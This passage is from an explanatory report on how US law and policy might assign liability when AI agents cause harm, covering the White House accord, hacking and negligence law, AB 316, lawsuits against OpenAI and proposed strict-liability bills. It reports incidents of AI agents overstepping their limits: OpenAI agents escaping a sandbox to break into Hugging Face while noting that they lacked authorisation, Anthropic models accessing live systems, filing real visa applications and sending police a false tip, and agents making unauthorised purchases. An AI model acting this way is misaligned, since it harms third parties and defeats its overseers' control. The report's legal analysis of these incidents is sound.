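Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds the 14-day wait almost absurd in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had earlier compared AI companies to a driver going 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow down to 50. After reading the new essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He thinks the driver should stop. Lifland also wants much more, but calls the wait "non-negligible" and sees some value in practising the technique before it matters most.

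### Whether the proposals serve Anthropic

Some critics suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. Dave Karpf, a media scholar, objects above all to who is setting the agenda. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported similar suspicions about warnings the company issued in June, days after it confidentially filed for the share sale. To sceptics, such warnings looked like a way to attract regulation to the most advanced models while Anthropic kept building them.

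Amodei acknowledged in September that his support for regulation had led to accusations of regulatory capture. Parts of his outline go against Anthropic's interests. He would keep liability and let states pass stricter laws, whereas a company seeking protection would want one lenient federal rule. The waiting period would also hurt the leading company most, because it delays use of the best model while rivals catch up. But established companies can afford licensed testers and resident evaluators more easily than new competitors can, and Anthropic's experience with evaluators might influence what the law eventually requires of everyone else.

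These arguments do not establish Amodei's motives, and an interested party can propose a useful rule. Keeping the company out of the decisions is the more practical safeguard against regulatory capture. Government testing, which Klobuchar wants, and the assignment of evaluators, which Anthropic proposed, would both help. A voluntary 14-day wait does not, because Anthropic decides when it applies and whether to continue it.

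According to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's September proposal within a day, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips AI companies use, had spoken against slowing down. Coordinating voluntary restraint also carries a legal risk, because US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, even when they have a good reason. A company that waits on its own avoids this risk but may lose ground to rivals that do not wait. A legal requirement would largely solve both problems, since each company would be obeying the government and all would face the same delay.

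### Competition with China

A US law cannot slow Chinese developers, so a delay might let them catch up. Amodei uses a version of this argument when he rejects a complete pause. But he argues that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz, who agrees, reports that Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for this purpose. Amodei also wants the two countries to cooperate on safety while the US keeps its export controls.

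Moran, defending the House bill, gave a simpler reply in a statement quoted by Roll Call, saying that AI will and should keep advancing but that people must keep the ability to control it. This argument works well for a kill switch, which does little harm to American competition with China until somebody uses it. It is less convincing for a waiting period, which slows American companies every time they build a better model.

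Amodei and Lifland's disagreement depends mainly on how long it will take to make very powerful AI safe. If a year or two is enough, the US might be able to slow down alone and stay ahead. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

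## The White House accord and what existing US law covers

While Congress debated whether officials should be able to block AI models, the Trump administration argued that companies already have good reason to be careful, because the people they harm can sue them. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI would be safest if its creators were "liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, also argues that existing liability law works better than new rules.

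### The case for relying on the courts

A company that faces liability instead of licensing can release a model without official approval. It chooses its own precautions and pays if they prove inadequate. This suits a technology that officials struggle to inspect. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball quotes Trump as saying it is "very hard" for an outsider to get into such complex models. House Speaker Mike Johnson added that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier House report on AI. A detailed statute passed this year could become outdated just as fast, whereas a judge can apply the existing standard of reasonable care to new technology.

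Supporters also worry about speed. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China at a Senate hearing on September 30. An approval rule delays careful companies along with careless ones, whereas a damages award falls only on a company that has caused harm.

Some people who want tougher law partly agree. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the same hearing that the common law, which judges develop case by case, is flexible enough to apply established liability principles to new situations, but he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. The administration's position depends on lawsuits being able to succeed, because a company that can escape payment under existing law would not have to follow rules in advance or pay damages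 afterwards.

### What the companies signed

On September 29, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and an executive order of the same day directed federal agencies to use it, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four "layers of controls and audits":

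- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
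- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

These layers could have helped at OpenAI, where one team saw agents misusing the company's systems in May but the leaders who restarted the tests in July did not know. An internal checking team that could report directly to the board might have passed the information on. The external auditor is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the accord names no auditors, so each company can presumably choose its own. The auditor also reports to the company's board, and the published terms do not give the government or the public a right to the findings.

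Trump called the accord "morally binding", but according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), it has no stated consequences for a company that ignores it. If a signatory cancels its external audit, no agency can fine it for breaking the accord, and a person its AI agent later injures probably cannot sue over the breach. Outsiders might not learn of the cancellation. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start.

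The accord may still matter in court. An injured person could cite it as evidence of what the leading companies consider reasonable care, which would help because there is no settled standard. A company that advertises independent audits without having them done might be deceiving its customers, which existing consumer law forbids.

### A duty to report without a penalty

Ten days after the signing, the administration took a firmer tone. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website during testing. The model found the real form because the practice form it was supposed to fill in failed to load, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of the applications. Another Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a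 homicide.

On October 9, the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, responded with a public statement, printed in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The Force said AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and called this process "not optional". The statement did not define an incident, cite a statute or set a penalty. The only agreement it mentioned was a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, presumably the accord, which is unenforceable.

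The Force held its first formal meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter. This began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The meeting commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers but discussed no new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, took charge of designing a reporting system. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary advice on handling incidents during training. At the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

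The administration then turned to incentives. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026) describes a December memo that gives federal agencies a year to encourage voluntary reports of cyber threats by easing companies' liability. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, from the software company Emergent, describes similar advice that the Force gave in November about action by regulators. Relief from regulatory action would still allow private lawsuits and might even help them, because reports can reveal who was responsible. Hugging Face and the Australian government could not identify their attacker until OpenAI came forward. Relief from private claims would be harder to reconcile with Bessent's argument, because it would remove the threat of lawsuits that is supposed to keep companies careful.

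### Hacking law and the missing intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal law against hacking. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson (*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, 2026) that he would not use it to bring charges over these attacks as the law stands.

The difficulty is proving the defendant's state of mind. The Act punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation. Under the Justice Department's guidance, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. This is straightforward when a person logs in with a stolen password, and manageable when a criminal tells an agent to break into a bank, because the instruction shows the intent. But OpenAI's staff had told the agents to solve problems inside a sandbox. The agents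 chose Hugging Face as a target, and OpenAI's alarm came only after the attack had ended.

Some of the agents wrote that they lacked authorisation. If an employee had written this before breaking in, a prosecutor could have charged the employee and probably the company, since US law often holds companies responsible for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work. Ohm told the Senate hearing that the published accounts would read like an indictment with a confession in it if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But software is not a legal person, and there is no settled rule for treating its reasoning as the company's knowledge. A company that moves a task from an employee to an agent may therefore reduce its exposure to criminal law without making the task safer.

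Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks repeated incidents weaken this defence. Kajunju told Johnson that only the first company whose agents broke out could say it did not know they might. After several incidents, a company that lets it happen again is at least acting knowingly.

How far this argument goes depends on what the company has to know. Suppose that each agent in a large test has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking into an outside computer, and that the agents act independently. With 30,000 agents, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. The company could then be nearly certain that somebody would suffer a break-in, without knowing who or when. Similarly, a haulage firm with thousands of lorries knows that some will crash, but nobody would say that it crashes them intentionally. Such general knowledge is good evidence of recklessness but weaker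 evidence that the company intended to enter a particular computer. The evidence of intent would be much stronger if the company saw a specific test getting out of control and let it continue.

Victims can also bring civil claims under the Act, but Congress excluded claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software. Someone who can show only that OpenAI was negligent in building its agents or its sandbox would have to sue under a different law.

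### Negligence, element by element

Negligence requires no intent, so it is the most natural claim for someone an agent has harmed by accident. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them a kind of harm the law compensates.

**Duty.** People and companies generally have to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property. The duty is much narrower for purely financial losses. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court denied compensation to businesses that lost customers because of a gas leak but suffered no injury or property damage. This limit matters for agents because much of the harm they do is financial. A company that loses sales because a stranger's agent disrupted a supplier may have no claim. The supplier has a better claim if the agent damaged its data, although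 courts differ on whether data counts as property for this purpose.

**Breach.** Ryan Calo, whose doubts about strict liability Axios reported, says a claimant would have to show that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. American judges sometimes assess carelessness with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a defendant should take a precaution if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss.

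Suppose an alarm sounds during a test. Stopping to investigate would cost the developer $200,000, and a break-in would cost its victims $10 million. If the chance of a break-in is 5%, the expected loss is $500,000, so the developer should stop. At 1%, the expected loss is $100,000, and continuing the test might be reasonable. Nobody can estimate this probability well, because agents have a short history and each new model may behave differently. Internal warnings are therefore important evidence. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack. If the report is right, a claimant could use those warnings to show that the company had reason to treat the probability as high.

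**Causation** requires that the harm would not have happened without the breach and that it was reasonably foreseeable. An agent's own choices complicate both requirements. A developer can argue that the agent would have caused the same harm another way even if the developer had fixed a known flaw, or that no one could have predicted how the agent would cause it.

**Harm.** Negligence law does not compensate people for near misses. The State Department, for example, processed none of the visa applications and reported no damage to its systems, so it would have had little to claim, even though the same behaviour on another website might have been costly. Most of the actions in the attack on Hugging Face failed too. A developer can therefore receive many warnings about an agent before having to pay anybody.

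Calo still expects negligence law to push AI companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. But it can do this only once enough claimants have the money and the evidence to sue. If a company takes every reasonable precaution and its agent does damage anyway, the victim bears the loss.

### When a deployer's agent speaks or makes a deal

The law is clearer when an agent deals with a deployer's own customers. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, concerned a chatbot on the airline's website. Jake Moffatt asked it about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. Another page on the site gave the correct rule, which did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

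Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told the customer. The tribunal took this as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. It found that the airline was responsible for all the information on its site, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect customers to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

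The decision does not bind American courts, or even other Canadian ones, but its reasoning would easily apply to an American deployer because the case depended on an ordinary relationship between a business and its customer. The tribunal did not have to decide whether the company that built the chatbot should share the cost. The decision also does not help a stranger whose computer an agent attacks, since that person has not relied on anything the agent said.

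Agents can also commit their users to a purchase. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. A shop can therefore usually treat an order from a customer's agent as the customer's own. Courts have much less experience with agents that exceed their instructions, as Operator did when it bought the eggs.

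### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that anyone intended harm. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), a federal appeals court allowed the agency to use this power against a hotel group whose weak security had let hackers steal customers' card details. The FTC could make a similar argument against a developer that tests hacking agents in a poorly secured sandbox.

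The words "likely to cause" let the FTC act before anyone can prove a loss, which a negligence claimant cannot do. But the injury has to fall on consumers, which is easy to show when an agent empties a customer's bank account and harder when it downloads a company's private code. The FTC also cannot normally fine a company for a first unfair practice. It usually obtains an order and seeks penalties if the company breaks it. In data security cases, such orders have often required an outside assessment every two years for 20 years. An FTC order could make external audits compulsory for an AI developer, but only after an investigation and only for that company.

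The agency has begun to use these powers. In mid-October, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation, opened that summer, into possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). A subpoena compels a company to hand over evidence but is not a finding that the company broke the law.

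The FTC's position within the administration is awkward. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, is investigating companies while helping to lead the Super Intelligence Force, which wants them to report incidents voluntarily. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, and Duball noticed that he left out the FTC.

### California's AB 316

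California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" the claimant alleges. This applies to companies that deploy AI agents as well as those that develop them.

AB 316 does not create a new right to compensation, so the claimant still has to prove every element of negligence or whatever other claim they bring. The defendant keeps its other defences and may present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, OpenAI could not escape liability by saying that the agents acted on their own, but it could still blame JFrog's software or Hugging Face's own security.

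AB 316 rules out the defence that the agents decided to act on their own, but a defendant may still be able to argue that it could not have foreseen what they would do, and both arguments can rest on the same facts. Courts will have to decide how far a defendant can use an agent's autonomy to show that the harm was unforeseeable. If they allow this broadly, AB 316 will mostly change how the defence is worded. The law is likely to have more effect as incidents accumulate, because each one makes the next easier to foresee.

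### The lawsuits testing these points

On September 29, the day of the White House accord, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. AB 316 is central to the lawsuit, which LASST filed in San Francisco Superior Court with the law firm Gerstein Harrow. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law by knowingly entering Hugging Face's systems without permission, or causing someone or something else to do so. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took or used data and introduced a "computer contaminant".

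The state law suits this case better than the federal one because "knowingly" is a lower bar than "intentionally", and because a company can cause access without carrying it out. LASST uses AB 316 to block the defence that the agents did the hacking, and argues that OpenAI both developed and deployed them. Knowledge is likely to be the hardest part to prove, because AB 316 removes a defence but does not show that OpenAI knew what was happening. LASST has to prove that from the record. It alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. This is a narrower form of Kajunju's argument, because it relies on what OpenAI had seen its own agents do.

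LASST may also have to defend its right to sue. The computer crime law gives a civil claim to the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data if they suffer a loss, and these computers belonged to Hugging Face. The suit asks the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". No court had ruled on the claims when Bot Mutiny described them in early October.

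Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the attack, which suggests that they are considering action under consumer protection, privacy or computer crime laws. Unlike LASST, they would not usually have to show a loss of their own.

Most of the other pending cases concern older uses of AI. OpenAI faces about a dozen lawsuits over ChatGPT, some of which allege that it contributed to a death. Patients have sued health insurers, claiming that AI systems wrongly denied care their doctors had recommended. The insurance cases could clarify when a deployer is liable for an automated decision, but they will not settle who pays when an agent harms a third party.

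Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its share sale, according to a Reuters report that Duball cites. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, worries about the opposite outcome. He told Bloomberg that existing law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it. Both warnings can be right, because a company may spend years defending a claim that the victim finally loses. Members of Congress have proposed bills to change what such a victim would have to prove.

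## Two US liability bills: fault or strict liability

In early October 2026, members of Congress published two different proposals to address cases in which people harmed by AI agents sue and lose. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1. It covers only hacking and still requires fault, so a developer that took reasonable precautions would not have to pay. On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would make developers pay for harm their agents cause even if the developers took reasonable care.

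### The Senate hearing on rogue agents

Hawley first described his plans on September 29, the day of the White House accord, and promoted them the next day at a hearing of the Senate subcommittee he chairs. He argued that agents are products, and that if one crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". Roll Call noted that this position put him at odds with the White House and much of his own party. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined Hawley's invitation to the hearing, which OpenAI said had arrived only the previous Friday.

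LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that the witnesses mostly agreed the most advanced systems will outgrow their developers' control. They emphasised different remedies. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, wanted independent researchers inside the companies with the same access as employees. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wanted developers to disclose their incident logs to third parties. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, focused on liability.

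Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company, described a different danger from the one in the Hugging Face attack. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), he said an AI model guided a human attacker into a water facility's control network and attempted more than 2,800 attacks on its login credentials. Existing hacking law can punish that attacker, whose intent is plain. But the attacker may be abroad or have no money, so the facility could win a lawsuit and still receive nothing. Legislators writing a liability law therefore have to decide whether the developer should also pay when someone else misuses its model.

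### Hawley and Murphy's bill

The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which it is hard to prove that a company intended what its agent did. As 葉 describes it, developers and operators would face both criminal and civil liability. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to adopt reasonable safeguards against hacking. An operator, the person or business running the agent, would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking.

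The legal standard for developers looks more like negligence than recklessness. Recklessness normally means consciously disregarding a serious risk, whereas "should have known" refers to what a careful company would have realised. Yet Roll Call reported that Hawley planned to make AI firms liable for "reckless design". The difference could decide a case like OpenAI's. On June 27, its on-call staff looked into an alarm and advised that the test could continue. If the law requires recklessness, OpenAI can argue that they honestly misjudged the danger. If it requires only negligence, that argument fails if a careful company would have stopped the test.

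The condition about hacking ability would seldom protect leading developers, because they measure how well their models can hack. OpenAI was doing so when its agents escaped. In court, the parties would mostly argue about which safeguards were reasonable, as in an ordinary negligence claim.

Operators have an easier defence. The Australian whose agent allegedly broke into a gym's booking software had asked only for a place in a class, and probably did not know or suspect that it would hack anything. A user who gives an agent a stranger's network address and tells it to get in by any means would have a much weaker defence. Hard cases would fall between these two, such as a business that lets an agent with hacking tools run unattended because its previous runs caused no trouble.

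The bill would let the US attorney general and state attorneys general prosecute developers and operators who commit, attempt or conspire to commit hacking crimes. Giving states this power would be unusual, since federal prosecutors normally bring federal criminal cases. Murphy said executives could go to prison. Boards might take that risk more seriously than damages, but prosecutors would still have to connect a particular executive to the missing safeguard. The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so these provisions could not apply to the July 2026 attack.

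Ohm urged Congress to amend the same Act so that consumers can sue developers and deployers when an agent carries out a cyberattack. Civil claims under the Act usually require a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The Act also excludes claims over negligently designed software, and a claim that a developer left out reasonable safeguards is very close to that. The amendment would have to override this exclusion, or victims would gain little.

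The bill is narrow, but it covers a problem that has occurred at more than one company. Anthropic disclosed in the summer that its models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations during security tests (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*). The bill would not help a customer whose agent buys a plane ticket to Japan instead of cheesecake ingredients, because no computer has been hacked.

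Reports differ on whether the senators have introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on October 1 that they had, while LaCasse wrote a day later that they planned to. Either way, the bill lapses in early January unless Congress passes it first.

### Trahan's CLAIM Act

CLAIM stands for Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct, according to Trahan's press release, carried by Targeted News Service. Trahan, who sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released the text as a discussion draft to invite comments before a bill is formally introduced. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third parties need this help most because customers at least have a contract with the company and can stop using the product.

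Reasonable care would be no defence, so Hugging Face's claim would not depend on whether OpenAI's staff should have stopped the test on June 27. Hugging Face would still have to prove that the agents were OpenAI's and that they caused its losses. The law would also have to cover an unreleased model that the developer was testing. OpenAI could still blame weaknesses in Hugging Face's security, because many US states reduce damages for the claimant's own fault even in strict liability cases.

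| | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can bring a case | Victims of hacking, and federal and state attorneys general | People an agent harms, including third parties |
| Against whom | Developers and operators | Developers |
| For what | Damage or loss from hacking | Harm that agents cause |
| Does reasonable care protect the developer? | Yes | No |
| Criminal penalties | Yes | No; it concerns claims for damages |
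| Status | Announced October 1, 2026 | Discussion draft, October 7, 2026 |

State legislators had already proposed versions of strict liability. A New York bill would make developers of models that cost more than $100 million strictly liable for injuries to people who were not using them, according to BillTrack50 (2025), and it was in committee in January 2026. Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) contains an unusual defence, under which the developer escapes strict liability if the model met the standard of care that applies to humans doing the same job. A court would then compare the agent with a competent person instead of examining how the company trained it. An agent that made an understandable booking error might pass that test, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face would fail it, because a human security tester who did the same would have gone far outside the job.

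### The AI LEAD Act of 2025

A year earlier, in September 2025, Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin introduced a much broader liability bill, the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems largely as products. According to the US Congress, the bill mainly concerns developers' and deployers' liability for harm "to business or consumer", so it would cover more than hacking.

The bill combined fault and strict liability. According to Drug & Device Law (2025), a product liability blog, it let claimants sue for negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or strict liability for a defective condition that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. The last claim requires proof of a defect but not of carelessness, whereas a pure strict liability rule would require neither. A claimant might argue that a shopping agent was defective because it could pay without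 asking the user. If the harm came from something the model had learned in training, it would be much harder to identify a defect or describe a safer design.

Deployers could be liable if they modified or misused a system without authorisation, but could ask a court to dismiss them from the case if the developer was available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This would give victims somebody to sue if the developer had gone bankrupt, without making every business that uses an agent a defendant in a lawsuit about the model. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the bill would also have covered injuries from before its enactment if the lawsuit began afterwards, and would have required foreign developers to appoint a US representative to receive legal papers.

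Drug & Device Law objected that the bill's findings about the harm AI had done relied on lawsuits in which no court had yet ruled on liability. However, courts were starting to accept such claims. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a judge let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer proceed.

Other proposals in Congress would protect developers or hold them only to a duty of care. The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill reproduced by congress.wiki, would give developers immunity when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer relied on their product while serving a client, as long as the developers had published the product's limitations and were not reckless. The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft from March 2026, would impose a duty of care on both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's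 *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

### A model bill for catastrophic harm

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, published two model bills for state legislatures. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* declares frontier models to be products and lists factors for deciding whether one is defective. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* makes developers liable whether or not the model is defective, and regardless of negligence, recklessness or intent. It classes the development, training and release of frontier models as "abnormally dangerous", a label courts have long applied to activities such as blasting, where serious risk remains however careful people are.

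This bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The first three criteria cover either a single event or harm that builds up over twelve months, with slightly different wording for each. Hawley's example of an agent that disables an emergency room might qualify as disruption of infrastructure. The attack on Hugging Face almost certainly would not qualify as a catastrophe.

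A numerical threshold is awkward for victims because their claims depend on how many other people are harmed. If a developer's models cause 99 deaths in a year and no other harm, the families have no claim under the bill, but one more death would give all of them a claim. The first victim's family might have to wait months to learn whether the bill applies, and then prove how the other 99 people died. The family could still sue for negligence in the meantime, because the bill leaves existing claims in place.

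If several frontier developers contributed to one model, for example because one built on another's, the bill makes them jointly and severally liable. A victim can collect the whole sum from any of them, and the company that pays can then recover a share from the others according to how much each contributed to the harm. If one is bankrupt, the remaining developers bear the loss, not the victim.

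The bill has a special clause on open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run. A developer that releases the weights is liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes from any use of the model, or of models derived from it, for five years. But the general rule covers all catastrophic harm from a frontier model, with no mention of foreseeability or a time limit. A court would have to decide whether the special clause restricts the general one. The clause also refers to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill does not properly define, so defendants could dispute its meaning too.

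The bill exempts deployers, users, cloud providers and universities unless they are responsible frontier developers or under common control with one. It also voids any contract that makes another business reimburse a developer for this liability because, according to the bill's findings, developers use contracts to pass liability to businesses that have little ability to test the models. Terms of service cannot force victims into private arbitration. Victims have six years to sue after they discover the injury or reasonably should have discovered it, and the state attorney general can also seek civil penalties.

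### When a precaution is worth paying for

The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues in its summary of the bill that strict liability gives developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. Negligence liability is meant to create the same incentive, but it sometimes fails to.

Suppose a developer's agents have a 1% chance of causing $500 million of damage. A better sandbox would cost $3 million and reduce the chance to 0.2%. The sandbox is worth buying because it would reduce the expected damage from $5 million to $1 million, which is $4 million less, for a cost of $3 million.

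If courts always recognised carelessness, the developer would buy the sandbox under a negligence rule. It would spend $3 million and owe nothing, because it had taken reasonable care, rather than expect to pay $5 million in damages. But if victims can prove fault only 30% of the time, perhaps because the evidence is inside the company, the developer's expected damages without the sandbox fall to $1.5 million. That is less than the sandbox costs, so the developer doesn't buy it.

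Under strict liability, the developer buys the sandbox because doing so lowers its expected costs from $5 million to $4 million, made up of $3 million for the sandbox and $1 million for the accidents it does not prevent.

| Rule | Expected cost without the sandbox | Expected cost with it | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, fault always proved | $5 million | $3 million | Yes |
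| Negligence, fault proved 30% of the time | $1.5 million | $3 million | No |
| Strict liability | $5 million | $4 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, developer can pay only $100 million | $1 million | $3.2 million | No |

The comparison unrealistically assumes that every strict liability claim succeeds. Victims still have to find out whose agent harmed them and prove that it caused the loss. If claims succeed with probability *q*, the developer expects to pay 5*q* million dollars without the sandbox and 3 + *q* million with it, so it buys the sandbox only if *q* is above 75%. Under negligence, it buys the sandbox if victims can prove fault more than 60% of the time. This threshold is lower because buying the sandbox frees the developer from all liability instead of four fifths of it. Strict liability therefore helps only if dropping the proof of fault makes claims much more likely to succeed.

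The last row concerns a developer that cannot pay for all the damage it might do. If it has only $100 million, it can lose no more than that, however large the accident. Its expected loss from an accident is $1 million without the sandbox and $200,000 with it. The sandbox costs $3 million and saves the developer only $800,000, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it, even though it is still worth the price to society as a whole. In this example, the developer must have more than $375 million to lose before strict liability changes its decision.

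### Compulsory insurance and what insurers offer

One remedy is to require developers to insure against the harm they might cause. A policy for the full $500 million would cost at least $5 million without the sandbox, since the insurer has to cover the expected damages. With the sandbox, the premium could fall to about $1 million plus the insurer's costs and profit. The $4 million saving would pay for the sandbox even if the developer had very little money of its own.

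This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has a working sandbox. Otherwise it charges careful and careless developers the same, and a developer saves nothing by being careful. An insurer would therefore want to inspect the developer before setting a price, and to know if the developer later relaxed its controls. The insurance also has to be large enough. If the law required $200 million of cover from a developer with $100 million, the developer and insurer together would have only $300 million at stake, less than the $375 million that makes the sandbox worthwhile.

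Since January 2026, optional clauses from Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, have let insurers exclude injuries and damage caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, has drafted a much wider clause that excludes practically any use of AI from policies that protect directors and professional firms. A business with either clause in its policy could deploy an agent believing that its existing insurance covers accidents, and learn that it does not only after one happens.

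Insurers also sell specialist cover for AI. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and the Canadian company Armilla sells policies, backed by Lloyd's of London underwriters, that cover losses when an AI product performs badly. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company tests agents against its own safety standard and arranges insurance for those that pass. Most of this cover is for businesses that sell or deploy AI products and need to reassure their customers, not for a developer whose research model attacks third parties.

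Developers themselves have fewer insurance options. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources thought the true figure was much lower. Unlike the $100 million company in the example, OpenAI could pay far more than that from its own funds. But the figure suggests that even a compulsory policy of $500 million might have been difficult to buy. A law requiring cover that no insurer sold would in effect forbid development, and lawmakers would have to decide whether they wanted that.

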